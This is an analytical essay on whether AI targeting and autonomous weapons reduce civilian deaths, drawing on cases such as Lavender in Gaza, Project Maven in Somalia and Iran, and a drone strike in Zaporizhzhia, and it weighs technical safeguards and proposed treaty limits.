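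Eleven months earlier, an American drone in the same city fired a missile at a car in a family's courtyard. It killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an aid organisation, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. A suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops at the airport three days before, and the crew and analysts, who had followed the car for about eight hours, believed Ahmadi was preparing an attack. Both missiles hit what the crews aimed at. The difference was that intelligence officers had studied Zawahiri's house for months.

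Stricter rules can also reduce civilian deaths when the weapons stay the same. In Afghanistan, international commanders tightened the rules for air strikes in late 2008 and again in July 2009, when General Stanley McChrystal restricted attacks on houses. The United Nations mission counted 552 civilian deaths from air strikes by international and Afghan government forces in 2008 and 359 in 2009, a fall of 35%, although the war was getting worse and more foreign troops were arriving. The aircraft and bombs were much the same in both years.

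A drone's long loiter time and good camera do not guarantee fewer civilian casualties either. Larry Lewis, an analyst at CNA, a research centre that advises the American military, examined classified records of strikes in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. He found that drone strikes were about ten times as likely as strikes by crewed aircraft to cause civilian casualties, and suggested that better training for drone crews could help. His finding covers only one year of one war, and drones and crewed aircraft were not assigned identical missions, but it is evidence against the assumption that civilian deaths fall automatically as technology improves.

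### Kherson and Sudan: pilots who aim at civilians

In the southern Ukrainian city of Kherson, Russian forces across the Dnipro river have used small, remotely piloted drones to chase civilians. The drones' cameras let the pilots see the people they are about to kill. In May 2025 the UN Human Rights Council's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine reported that such attacks had killed almost 150 civilians in and around the city since July 2024. Pilots attacked people on foot, on bicycles and in cars, and hit ambulances. Russian Telegram channels posted videos of the attacks. The commission concluded that the attacks amounted to the crime against humanity of murder and were part of a coordinated state policy. Russia denies that it targets civilians.

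The UN human rights office counted at least 395 civilians killed and 2,635 injured by short-range drones across Ukraine between February 2022 and April 2025. Most of the victims were in Ukrainian-controlled territory.

In Kherson, accuracy made a crime easier. Drone pilots could follow a single cyclist, which artillery cannot do. The pilots could already tell civilians from soldiers, so software that did this would not have helped the cyclists. If the commission is right that the attacks were a policy, Arkin's remedy for rage would not have helped much either, because a machine would carry out the policy without rage. If some pilots held back, for example after seeing a child, the casualty figures would not record it. An autonomous weapon with the same orders would not hold back.

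Sudan's civil war, between the army and a paramilitary force called the Rapid Support Forces, has followed the same pattern. Bellini (2026), in *Sudan's drone war*, calls drones the deadliest weapon against civilians there. In December 2025 drones struck a kindergarten in the town of Kalogi and then the hospital treating the wounded. The World Health Organization reported 114 deaths, including 63 children. There is no good evidence that either side's drones choose their own targets, so people probably selected both buildings.

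### Gaza: a list of 37,000 names

Israel's Lavender program is a decision-support system that does not fire weapons. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), by Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian casualties, reports that Lavender at one stage marked 37,000 people as potential targets. An intelligence officer described adding nothing to the checks except a stamp of approval.

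Officers reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name. At that rate, one officer could check all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or 26 working days. Sources told +972 Magazine that the list had an error rate of about 10%. If they were right, about 3,700 people on it did not meet even the army's own standard for inclusion. Nobody has published how many of them the army attacked.

The program affected both S and c. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a newer system had produced 100 in a day, half of which the army attacked. People set the pace of these checks and the limits that applied afterwards, including the order that set a limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior operative. According to +972's sources, the army also preferred unguided bombs for junior operatives, to save expensive ones,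 and often struck when the men were at home with their families.

Anonymous officers say the army used Lavender, software meant to identify people individually, with some of the least precise bombs in its arsenal and chose to save its accurate ones. The army rejects their accounts and says its analysts check independently whether each target is lawful. If the army is right, Lavender shows much less about restraint than its critics think. But in neither account did the program set how many bystanders a strike was allowed to kill.

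### Project Maven, from Somalia to Iran

Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition programme, is the best-documented American case, and it is also decision support. In October 2019, while American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the ground commander then called in an attack, and helicopters killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat. He said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The American military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

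In this case, the software correctly detected a vehicle but did not establish who was inside. The better detection led to an attack that would otherwise not have happened.

Somalia offers something closer to a before-and-after comparison. The Pentagon introduced Maven there in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) cites Airwars's counts of alleged American strikes in the two years before and the two years after.

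| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum count | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the increase in strikes and about 19 from the increase in deaths per strike. The larger part came from S, as Russell's objection would predict.

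None of this shows that Maven caused the increase. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The Intercept (2020) reported that this removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Brian Castner of Amnesty International told the American news programme Democracy Now! that the new standard was "reasonable certainty", meaning "you're pretty sure that there aren't civilians" present. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) found that reported strikes rose dramatically after the directive. Officers lower down the chain of command could also approve strikes, so several things changed within a year. The "before" column includes nine months under the looser rules, which makes the comparison even harder to interpret.

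The figures show no sign that AI targeting reduced harm in Somalia, which counts against the claim that it did. Manson reports that the early models correctly detected fewer than 30% of objects in new and difficult terrain, and at times fewer than 10%, though not specifically in Somalia. Palantir, which makes the main Maven software, says its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

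The American military often cannot say whether AI had a part in a given death. On the night of 2 February 2024 it struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and a senior official said that machine learning had helped to find them. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the Pentagon later sent his family a letter of condolence. A military spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had been used in the strike that killed him, and then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85. An armed force that does not record which strikes used AI probably cannot find out whether its software saves lives.

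The deadliest case came on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, when two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission put the deaths at 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Lotz's *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (2026) reports that more than 120 of the dead were children.

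A Tomahawk flies to coordinates that people have given it, so it is not an autonomous weapon. These two were accurate, but the mistake came earlier. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of Bloomberg's investigation, officials in an unreleased Pentagon review attributed the mistake to outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI.

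Three sources told CNN that the targeting platform contained warnings to recheck old intelligence and that officials ignored them for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, the restraint was already in the system and people overrode it, much as the operators of Arkin's governor could have overridden a refusal. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision. The Pentagon has not published its review.

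The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of "launching an indiscriminate attack" (quoted in Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). In law, an attack is indiscriminate if nobody directs it at a specific military target, however accurate the weapon, so the term can apply even to a missile that can hit a chosen building. The mission also rejected the possibility that the missiles had hit the school by accident during an attack on a neighbouring military facility. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, had said in March, while the military was still investigating, that "we never target civilians" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

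Precise weapons hit the wrong buildings for similar reasons long before AI. In May 1999 American aircraft dropped guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because intelligence officers using old maps believed the building was a Yugoslav arms agency. Maven speeds up targeting. The head of the American agency that runs it said it could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, and that a team of 20 using it had outperformed the 2,000 people who chose targets for the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In the first days of the Iran war, American and Israeli forces attacked far more sites than in any of their other recent campaigns, according to Airwars. With so many targets, even a small error rate can produce many wrong strikes. If one target in 500 were wrong, 1,000 decisions an hour would produce two mistakes an hour.

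In all these cases, people set the limits that mattered. A president relaxed the standard of certainty for strikes in Somalia, and Israeli officers reportedly decided how many bystander deaths to accept in killing a militant. Better software might have prevented the strike on Minab by comparing the old images with new ones and halting the attack. It would not have prevented the other decisions, because the people making them knew what the limits were.

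### The few autonomous attacks on record

Reports of attacks by autonomous weapons are much rarer. The first famous one came from Libya. In 2021, a UN panel of experts reported that forces loyal to the internationally recognised government had pursued retreating fighters and supply convoys in 2020. According to the panel, drones and autonomous weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2 had "hunted down and remotely engaged" them, and the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator.

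The case is weaker than headlines at the time suggested. The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, or that one had chosen its own target in a particular attack. The manufacturer's chief executive said afterwards that the drone attacks only on an operator's order. Russell accepts that the weapons acted autonomously, and he objects that the attackers hunted soldiers in full retreat, which he considers a breach of military necessity. Most military lawyers would disagree, because retreating soldiers who have not surrendered are still lawful targets. The episode provides no evidence about civilian deaths, since the report did not describe any from the Kargu-2.

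The drone that killed three people at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 is better evidence of autonomy. Yildirim (2026), in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*, says these could be the first reported civilian deaths from a completely AI-driven system in the war. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) explains why Ukrainian investigators believe no person guided the drone. It flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Russia had not encrypted its onboard computer, so the investigators could read the terrain images it navigated by and the code that determined its targets.

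This account comes from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in it, although New York Times reporters photographed the computers in the wreckage of two similar drones. The three deaths are also a poor test of machine precision, because the software chose only which part of the petrol station to hit. If the drone had struck the propane tanks as intended, the explosion might have killed more people.

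Ukraine has also been testing autonomous target selection in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov. As of late August 2026, no deaths had been reported from those tests. Including the Bakhmut attack of 2024, which reportedly killed at least two soldiers, there are only a handful of cases, each with a different weapon and kind of target. They are too few and too varied to show whether autonomous weapons kill fewer civilians than piloted ones. The much longer records of drones and decision-support systems cannot settle the question either, because they show what armies do with better targeting when a person can still refuse to strike.

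A regulator might need data from thousands of attacks to apply Simpson and Müller's test. Suppose the test allows no more than one wrongful attack in 1,000. If none of n attacks is wrongful, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The regulator would therefore need around 3,000 attacks with known results, none of them wrongful, in conditions like those where the army plans to use the weapon. It would also need a comparable figure for piloted weapons on the same kind of mission.

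Russia and Ukraine already use drones by the million, so they could launch 3,000 autonomous ones in a day or two. Finding out what each one hit would be harder, because a drone without a radio link sends back no picture and destroys most of its own records when it explodes. The side that launched it may never learn whom it killed, and in a place like Zaporizhzhia the people who do know are across the front line.

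## Which technical measures could keep restraint in place?

An army that cannot find out whom its drones killed has to restrain them before launch. Engineers know several ways to do this. A limit may have to stop a malfunctioning weapon, an operator who ignores orders, a thief or buyer who obtains the weapon, or the state that owns it. The state is the hardest to stop because it employs the engineers and holds the passwords.

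This table shows whom each measure would stop if it worked as designed.

| Measure | Malfunctioning weapon | Operator | Thief or buyer | State that owns it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software limits on area and time | Yes, while the weapon knows its position | Yes, if only commanders can change them | Partly | No |
| Self-destruction | Usually | Only after the set time | Only after the set time | No |
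| Self-deactivation (a battery runs down) | Yes, after a while | Yes, after a while | Until they replace the battery | Until it replaces the battery |
| Coded lock | Only while locked | Yes, without the code | Yes, if tampering disables the weapon | No |
| Signed software | Only if a file is corrupt | Yes | Partly | No |
| Human approval of each attack | Partly, while the link works | No, unless a second person must agree | No | No |
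| Large payload, or sensors that register only vehicles | Protects people on foot, not passengers | Same | Same, unless they rebuild it | Same, unless it rebuilds it |

### Limits on area and time

The simplest limit is a boundary on a map and a deadline. The weapon checks its position and clock against these and breaks off when it reaches either. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs American autonomous weapons, similarly requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator before continuing. The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS also lists a defined perimeter among its measures.

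Limiting the area a weapon may search protects civilians even if its recognition software gets no better. Suppose 50 civilians are outdoors in each square kilometre, and the software mislabels 0.1% of them as combatants. A weapon that searches 20 square kilometres will pass over about 1,000 civilians and mislabel about one. If the commander cuts the area to two square kilometres, the weapon will pass over about 100 civilians and mislabel one in only about one mission in ten.

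To stay inside a geographic boundary, a weapon has to know where it is, and both armies in Ukraine jam satellite navigation. Designers must therefore decide what the weapon does when it can't tell where it is. Breaking off is safer for civilians, but it lets the enemy stop an attack by jamming, so commanders have a reason to ask for a weapon that carries on. It is also as easy to draw the boundary around a town as around a trench.

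A drone's battery limits its range, whatever its software does. A drone that flies at 60 kilometres an hour for 20 minutes cannot get more than 20 kilometres from its launch point. But its owner chooses the launch point, and in June 2025 Ukraine launched drones from lorries deep inside Russia.

### How DJI's no-fly zones came and went

Engineers call these boundaries geofences, and the longest experience with them comes from civilian drones. The Chinese company DJI, the largest maker of such drones, introduced them voluntarily in 2013, when few countries had rules for small drones. According to Fortune (2015), the drone compared its satellite position with a map of no-fly zones, warned the pilot through a phone app and would not enter a restricted area. The zones covered places such as airports, government buildings and prisons, and DJI was working to add temporary zones, such as stadiums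 during matches. A pilot with a good reason to fly in a zone could ask DJI to unlock it.

DJI began to undo this in January 2024, when it announced that it would replace its own map with data from national aviation authorities, starting in ten European countries that included Germany, France and the United Kingdom (DJI, 2024). On 13 January 2025 the change reached the United States, where the no-fly zones became "Enhanced Warning Zones". According to DJI (2025), the app would alert pilots in those zones and leave them to decide whether to fly. DroneDJ's *DJI’s global drone geofencing update puts pilots in charge* (2025) reports that DJI started extending the change to all its remaining markets on 17 November 2025 and planned to close its unlocking service by early 2026.

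DJI gave several reasons for the change. Aviation authorities hold pilots responsible for where they fly, and in more than a decade regulators had not made geofencing compulsory. DJI's maps around airports did not always match the official ones. Pilots with official permission, including emergency services, still had to wait for DJI's staff to review their requests, which DroneDJ says could take hours or days. The company denied that it was responding to American threats to ban its products. It also said that the system had always been a tool for education, not enforcement, although the software could keep a drone on the ground.

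DJI reported no evidence of increased risk in Europe after the change there, but the company has an interest in saying so, and a year is a short time to look for rare accidents. The best-known collision doesn't show whether relaxing the zones increases risk either. In January 2025 a small DJI drone damaged an aircraft fighting wildfires in Los Angeles, but this was days before DJI relaxed its American zones, so the old system had not prevented it. The pilot later received 14 days in prison, 30 days of home detention and a $156,000 fine.

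DJI's argument relies on punishment of this kind replacing prevention. Most drones now have to broadcast an identification signal, called Remote ID, that works like a number plate. But Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones in restricted areas* (2025) points out that pilots can switch the signal off on drones lighter than 250 grams, which also lost their geofence. In a war, neither side's drones identify themselves to the enemy, and no police force pursues the pilots.

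DJI's geofence was meant to stop careless drone pilots and worked mainly against them, but it did not constrain DJI itself. No law required the company to keep its flight prohibitions, and it turned them into warnings through a software update that American pilots installed by tapping a button. An army with geofenced weapons would likewise control both the map and the updates. It would also get the same complaints from users whom the system had wrongly blocked, and soldiers under fire would be less patient than civilian pilots.

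### Self-destruction and flat batteries

The law on mines already sets numerical standards for weapons that must stop working. *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a reprint by the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining, includes the CCW's protocol on mines as amended in 1996. These standards apply to anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance, and to those that soldiers lay outside fenced and guarded areas. At most 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up that makes it inert, usually a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

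If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may remain intact after a month, and up to ten may still be dangerous after four months. If 10% still have not self-destructed by then, and the two mechanisms fail independently, the four-month limit allows the back-up to fail at most once in 100 times. Two fairly ordinary mechanisms together meet a strict standard, provided no single fault, such as a bad production batch, disables both.

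A manufacturer can test whether its mines stop working on time. If it lays about 3,000 mines on a range and none still works after 120 days, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, by the rule of thumb that a regulator might use for wrongful attacks. Testers cannot do the same for drones that attack people behind the enemy's lines, so a limit on how long a weapon works is much easier to certify than a limit on whom it attacks.

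Most small attack drones run out of power within an hour, so the mine standard would matter most for autonomous weapons that land and wait for a target, and for lost ones that somebody else might find. It would not prevent deliberate misuse, because a weapon that becomes inert after a month can still kill before then. States found even this modest rule difficult to accept, and the protocol let them put off compliance for up to nine years for mines they had already made.

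### Coded locks

The best-known lock on a weapon is the permissive action link, which prevents the use of an American nuclear weapon until somebody enters the correct code. It dates from the early 1960s, after American inspectors found nuclear bombs on allied aircraft in Europe, ready to take off, with one young American sentry guarding each plane. Later versions disable the weapon after a few wrong codes. The designers gave up on building an unbreakable lock, so they made the weapon stop working if anybody tampers with it. It then has to go back to the factory.

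These locks can stop a pilot, an ally or a thief from using a weapon, but not the government that holds the codes, because their purpose is to keep the decision with the president. The armed forces resisted them for years. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had set the unlocking code at its missile silos to eight zeros, which the Air Force denies. If Blair was right, the Air Force made its own lock useless because it feared delay more than misuse. The Navy did without such locks on its submarines, partly because a submerged crew cannot count on receiving a code.

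Drone crews near the front have the same difficulty with communications, and there are far more of them. Nuclear locks protect a few thousand expensive weapons that no country has used in war since 1945. If a tamper-resistant lock cost $100, it would add 17% to the roughly $580 that Ukraine budgeted for each small drone in 2025, and thousands of crews would need new codes every day. The lock would also not change how the weapon behaves once unlocked.

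In the Scientific American article *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*, Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain proposed that a missile or tank stop working on a set date unless it received a coded renewal from a satellite. He was writing after the Islamic State captured the American equipment of three Iraqi army divisions in Mosul in 2014. The owner would routinely renew its own weapons and let stolen ones lapse. Zittrain thought existing authentication methods were good enough to build this.

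Zittrain also warned that the switch might fail when its owner needed it, or that an enemy might trigger it. Tanks start without a key because keys get lost on a battlefield. Governments that trusted the switch might also sell more weapons, which would make matters worse if it turned out to be easy to bypass. Unlike most coded locks, a version that the supplier must keep renewing would restrain a state, because the buyer's government could lose the use of its weapons. Nothing comparable restrains the supplier.

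### Signed software

A digital signature lets a machine check that a file comes from a particular source and that nobody has altered it since. The signer uses a secret key to compute a code from the file, and the machine uses a matching public key to check the code. Smartphones use this method to reject altered operating systems. A weapon could use it to reject any target list that lacks an approved signature, which would stop an operator in the field from adding ambulances to the list.

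Signatures could also help enforce the U.S. Department of Defense directive's requirement that autonomous weapons subject to senior review be reviewed again if their algorithms, targets or missions change substantially. At present, people have to notice the change and report it. If the reviewing office signed every software version it approved, weapons could be built to run only those versions.

The secure server that Vanderelst and Winfield considered for their ethical robot would work in a similar way, and the robot would shut down if the server's check failed. They doubted that this would deter determined hackers or unethical designers, and a designer could leave the check out. A drone over a jammed front line also cannot reach a server. Checking before launch would solve that, although whoever controlled the launch site might control the server too.

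A digital signature shows who approved a file, but not whether the instructions in it are lawful. If a defence ministry holds the key, it can sign a list of civilians as easily as a list of tanks. A thief without the key cannot sign new files but still has a working sensor, motor and explosive, so the protection depends largely on how hard it is to replace the weapon's computer. Some wartime manufacturers do not even encrypt that computer, as the Zaporizhzhia drone showed.

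### Human approval and jammed radios

Requiring a person to approve each attack depends on a working link between that person and the weapon. Designers must decide what the weapon does when an enemy jams that link. If it waits for approval, the enemy can protect itself by jamming, but if it attacks without approval, jamming removes the human from the decision.

The 2012 version of the U.S. Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, since replaced, covered uncrewed craft carrying semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets a person has selected. It required designers to ensure that such a system would not choose new targets by itself after losing contact, though the system could still attack a target that an authorised person had already selected. Earlier versions of AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, worked much like this and could keep pursuing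 a selected target after the link failed.

This compromise preserves much of what armies want from autonomy. Autonomous navigation has reportedly raised the hit rates of Ukrainian drones, and it does not require the software to choose the target. But the compromise rules out searching an area the pilot has not yet seen, and it fails if jamming starts early. An optical fibre can keep the pilot in contact even then, but the cable adds weight and can snag or break.

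The requirement for human approval of attacks is also easy to drop. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out an entire mission alone. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. If so, only a design setting and an operating procedure keep the Altius from being used as an autonomous weapon, and an army could change both. In June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomy, the policy on which American restraint rests, within 90 days and to review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026).

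Human approval also protects nobody if the person approves whatever the software proposes without checking it, as an Israeli officer described doing with the Lavender targeting system. Requiring two people to agree, as Arkin's ethical governor did for overrides, helps against one reckless operator but not against an order given to both.

### Could outsiders check the software?

A state could agree to restrain its weapons and let others inspect them. Inspecting target lists would work badly, because a government could show inspectors a lawful list and load a different one later. Recent proposals for checking military AI therefore focus on things that are harder to change quickly, especially the computing power and data used to build the software.

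*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that several parties should jointly verify military systems, which their developers now mostly check themselves. It suggests that inspectors could measure computing power, and compares the task with nuclear monitoring. The proposal depends on research confirming that limits on computing power reduce military risk. The paper also warns that some high-risk autonomous weapons would "inherently resist verification", and expresses hope that early talks will discourage states from developing them.

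*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) surveys the available methods and rates limits on interconnect bandwidth as relatively promising. These limits cap how fast AI chips can exchange data with chips outside their own small group. Training a very large model needs thousands of chips working together, so the cap would greatly slow training while leaving the chips useful for running finished models. According to the survey, research on verification is nascent and some of it needs a long lead time. Most of these methods are still designs and have no record of use in an arms agreement.

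Limits on computing could restrain the large models that help plan campaigns, but they would hardly affect the software inside a drone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers a rule against very large models specialised for military use, which inspectors might check through limits on training with weapons data. It concedes, however, that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow applications. Recognising a person or a propane tank is one such application, and the drone in Zaporizhzhia did it with a small commercial computer.

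### Why physical limits hold better

A physical limit leaves out a capability instead of forbidding its use. An anti-vehicle mine typically detonates only under a load of more than 100 kilograms, so a person can usually walk over one unharmed, and this limit doesn't depend on instructions. The same principle would apply to an autonomous weapon whose only sensor detects active radars, as the Harpy's does, or the heat and metal of a large engine.

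A minimum weight is another physical limit, and inspectors could check it with scales. In a draft on cluster munitions, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2010) defined an explosive submunition partly as one weighing less than 20 kilograms. States never adopted that draft, but the method could work for drones. If a rule forbade autonomous weapons lighter than 50 kilograms, a container that carries 27 tonnes would hold at most 540 permitted weapons. A million would fill about 1,850 containers, compared with 150 to 300 for a million small drones of the type now flying in Ukraine.

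A minimum weight for autonomous weapons would mainly obstruct the attack that Russell fears most, in which a few people use a very large number of tiny weapons. An attacker with heavy weapons needs much of what an air force needs, including money, transport and launch crews. The rule would not prevent mass killing, because a 50-kilogram weapon can carry enough explosive to kill dozens of people in a crowded square, and Russia already launches heavier drones by the hundred.

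The main advantage of a physical limit over a software one is that it takes more work to reverse. An army can copy a new target list to 100,000 drones in an afternoon. If fitting a camera and a new computer took one hour per drone, converting them all would take 100,000 hours, or about a year's work for 50 people. They would need parts and workshops, and some of them might talk. Foreign intelligence services would have months to notice. A physical limit therefore constrains even the owner to some extent, unlike a password, which the owner always has.

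The protection lasts only as long as conversion remains slow. Cameras and small computers are cheap, and Ukrainian workshops rebuild large numbers of civilian drones for war. A heavy missile with a radar seeker is much harder to convert than a general-purpose quadcopter with a spare socket. A rule about sensors would therefore protect people better if it also covered how easily somebody could swap the sensors.

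Vehicle sensors would also leave many civilians at risk, because a weapon that responds to large engines may attack a bus as readily as an armoured personnel carrier. A minimum payload would make massacres harder to organise, but it could kill more bystanders in some lawful strikes. A small charge usually endangers fewer bystanders when the target is lawful, so the duty to take precautions favours it.

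Armies already treat attacks on objects differently from attacks on people. The current American directive exempts from senior review some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. The 2012 version barred comparable weapons from selecting humans as targets. A vehicles-only rule would weaken missile defence only slightly. It would limit attacks on infantry much more, because soldiers in Ukraine often move on foot in small groups to avoid drones, and a weapon that registers only vehicles cannot find them. Armies could still use remotely piloted drones against infantry, but each would need a pilot and a link that survives jamming. This would be hardest on the side with fewer soldiers, which has the most to gain from weapons that need no crew.

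## Which legal limits have been proposed, and what have states agreed?

An army that gives up weapons able to find infantry will want its enemies to give them up too, and its own government could lift the limit at any time. A treaty is the usual answer to both problems. Some proposals would ban a type of weapon for everyone, while others would ban only certain uses. The choice matters because a weapon that can either spare civilians or hunt them has lawful uses, so a ban limited to weapons with no lawful use would not cover it.

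### Bans on a kind of weapon

In 2012 Human Rights Watch called for a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons before armies fielded them. A ban on every weapon that chooses its own targets would leave none to misuse, but it would also cover the guns that warships use against incoming missiles, which few navies would give up. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that avoided this problem by calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons only. But it is hard to decide which weapons are offensive. An air force can call the Harpy defensive because it protects pilots from enemy missiles, even when it is circling over enemy territory.

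Most campaigners now want to ban only some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Human Rights Watch proposes banning those that target people or that inherently operate without meaningful human control, and allowing the others only under such control. No treaty defines "meaningful human control", but it roughly means that a person understands the weapon and its surroundings well enough to foresee what it will hit, and can stop it in time.

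The Red Cross has held a similar position since 2021. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and any that target people. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only in places without civilians. Armies would also have to limit the area, duration and scale of each use, and a person would have to be able to intervene.

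Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has called for a similar ban. According to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, it would cover weapons that target people "whether by design or in practice". If the ban covered only design, a manufacturer could sell a drone that hunts people as one that hunts vehicles. Including weapons that target people in practice would address this, but usually only after someone had been killed.

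A ban on targeting people restricts only what the software looks for, so a weapon that recognises army lorries could still kill twenty soldiers sitting in the back of one. The ban is still well suited to the dual-use problem, because software that does not detect people cannot hunt for those named on a list. But it would deny weapons that target people to careful commanders as well as to murderers.

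Another approach sets a minimum size. Its model is the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which followed the Russian army's development of a bullet that exploded inside the body. An ordinary bullet already puts a soldier out of action, so the explosion added only suffering. The signatories agreed not to use explosive projectiles lighter than 400 grams against each other. This limit separated rifle bullets from artillery shells, so no one had to judge a weapon's purpose.

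Russell has suggested a similar rule for autonomous weapons, with a minimum weight and a minimum explosive payload. States could keep autonomous tanks, ships and aircraft but not tiny drones that each kill one person. Russell campaigns for a wider ban and sees this rule as a compromise. It would leave heavier weapons legal, including any that might start or escalate a war by mistake.

The 400-gram limit has not held up well either. Air forces have for decades fired explosive cannon shells that weigh less than that, because the states that set the limit in 1868 had not foreseen aircraft. Most governments still accept that nobody should use exploding bullets against people, so the rule's purpose has lasted better than its number, even though a weight limit is supposed to be more durable than a general purpose.

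In 2019 Arkin, Russell, Scharre and four other researchers looked for a position they could all support and proposed a temporary moratorium on developing, deploying, transferring and using anti-personnel autonomous weapons, possibly with exceptions. States would use the time to study the risks and find out whether such weapons could follow the law of war as well as people do. The researchers also proposed work on preventing accidental escalation and on keeping the weapons away from criminals and terrorists.

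Arkin, who thinks robots could behave better than soldiers, and Russell, who fears massacres by swarms, could agree on a moratorium because it postpones their disagreement. A moratorium would have to end in either a ban or a decision to allow the weapons, and the evidence to choose between these would be hard to collect while nobody was using the weapons.

### Caps on use

The alternative to a ban is to let armies keep autonomous weapons but limit each operation. Under the December 2025 draft from the UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, states should restrict the types of target, the duration and geographical area of each operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. The draft gave no figures for these limits.

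The effect of a cap on the number of attacks depends on whether it applies to each weapon or to each human order. Most small attack drones explode on their target, so each makes at most one attack. If the cap applies to each weapon, a launch of 100,000 such drones would comply with a limit of one. If it instead limits each human order to 50 autonomous attacks, the same launch would need 2,000 separate orders. That would restore much of what Russell fears losing, the need for many people to take part, any of whom might refuse. The draft's phrase "the scale of the operation" suggests a cap on each order, but its next words concern what the weapons can do autonomously, and a defence ministry could choose to apply the cap to each weapon.

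The table shows how each proposal would treat three cases.

| Proposal | Small drone that recognises people | Heavy weapon that recognises only tanks | 100,000 one-shot drones that recognise people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on all autonomous weapons | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Red Cross position | Banned | Legal within limits on place, time and scale | Banned |
| Minimum weight and payload | Banned | Legal | Banned unless each is heavy enough |
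| Moratorium of 2019 | Banned for a time | Legal | Banned for a time |
| Caps on use | Legal within the caps | Legal within the caps | Depends on whether the cap covers the weapon or the order |
| Existing law only | Legal if it can be used lawfully | Legal | Legal to own, and to use if every attack is lawful |

### The case for leaving the law alone

Russia and the United States are the most prominent defenders of the position in the last row. Both argue that existing law is sufficient, according to a Reuters report carried by the Indian news site ThePrint. Their argument has some force, because attacking civilians is already a war crime, whatever weapon the attacker uses and whoever chose the targets. A new treaty would probably not stop a government willing to break that rule, and it would deprive governments that comply of useful weapons.

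However, existing law does little to restrict ownership of these weapons. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to review new weapons before using them, and the United States, which has not joined it, also conducts reviews. Reviewers ask whether the law would forbid using the weapon in some or all circumstances. A drone that can tell soldiers from civilians does well in such a review, although the same ability would let its owner single out civilians. Existing law therefore leaves a government free to stockpile such weapons and relies on it not to misuse them.

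Lawyers also disagree about what existing law requires. The Red Cross and Sari differ on whether the duty to verify targets allows a commander to launch a weapon before knowing what it will hit. Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the Group of Governmental Experts, told Reuters that other states want new rules to close supposed gaps in accountability, since the law places duties on states and people, not machines.

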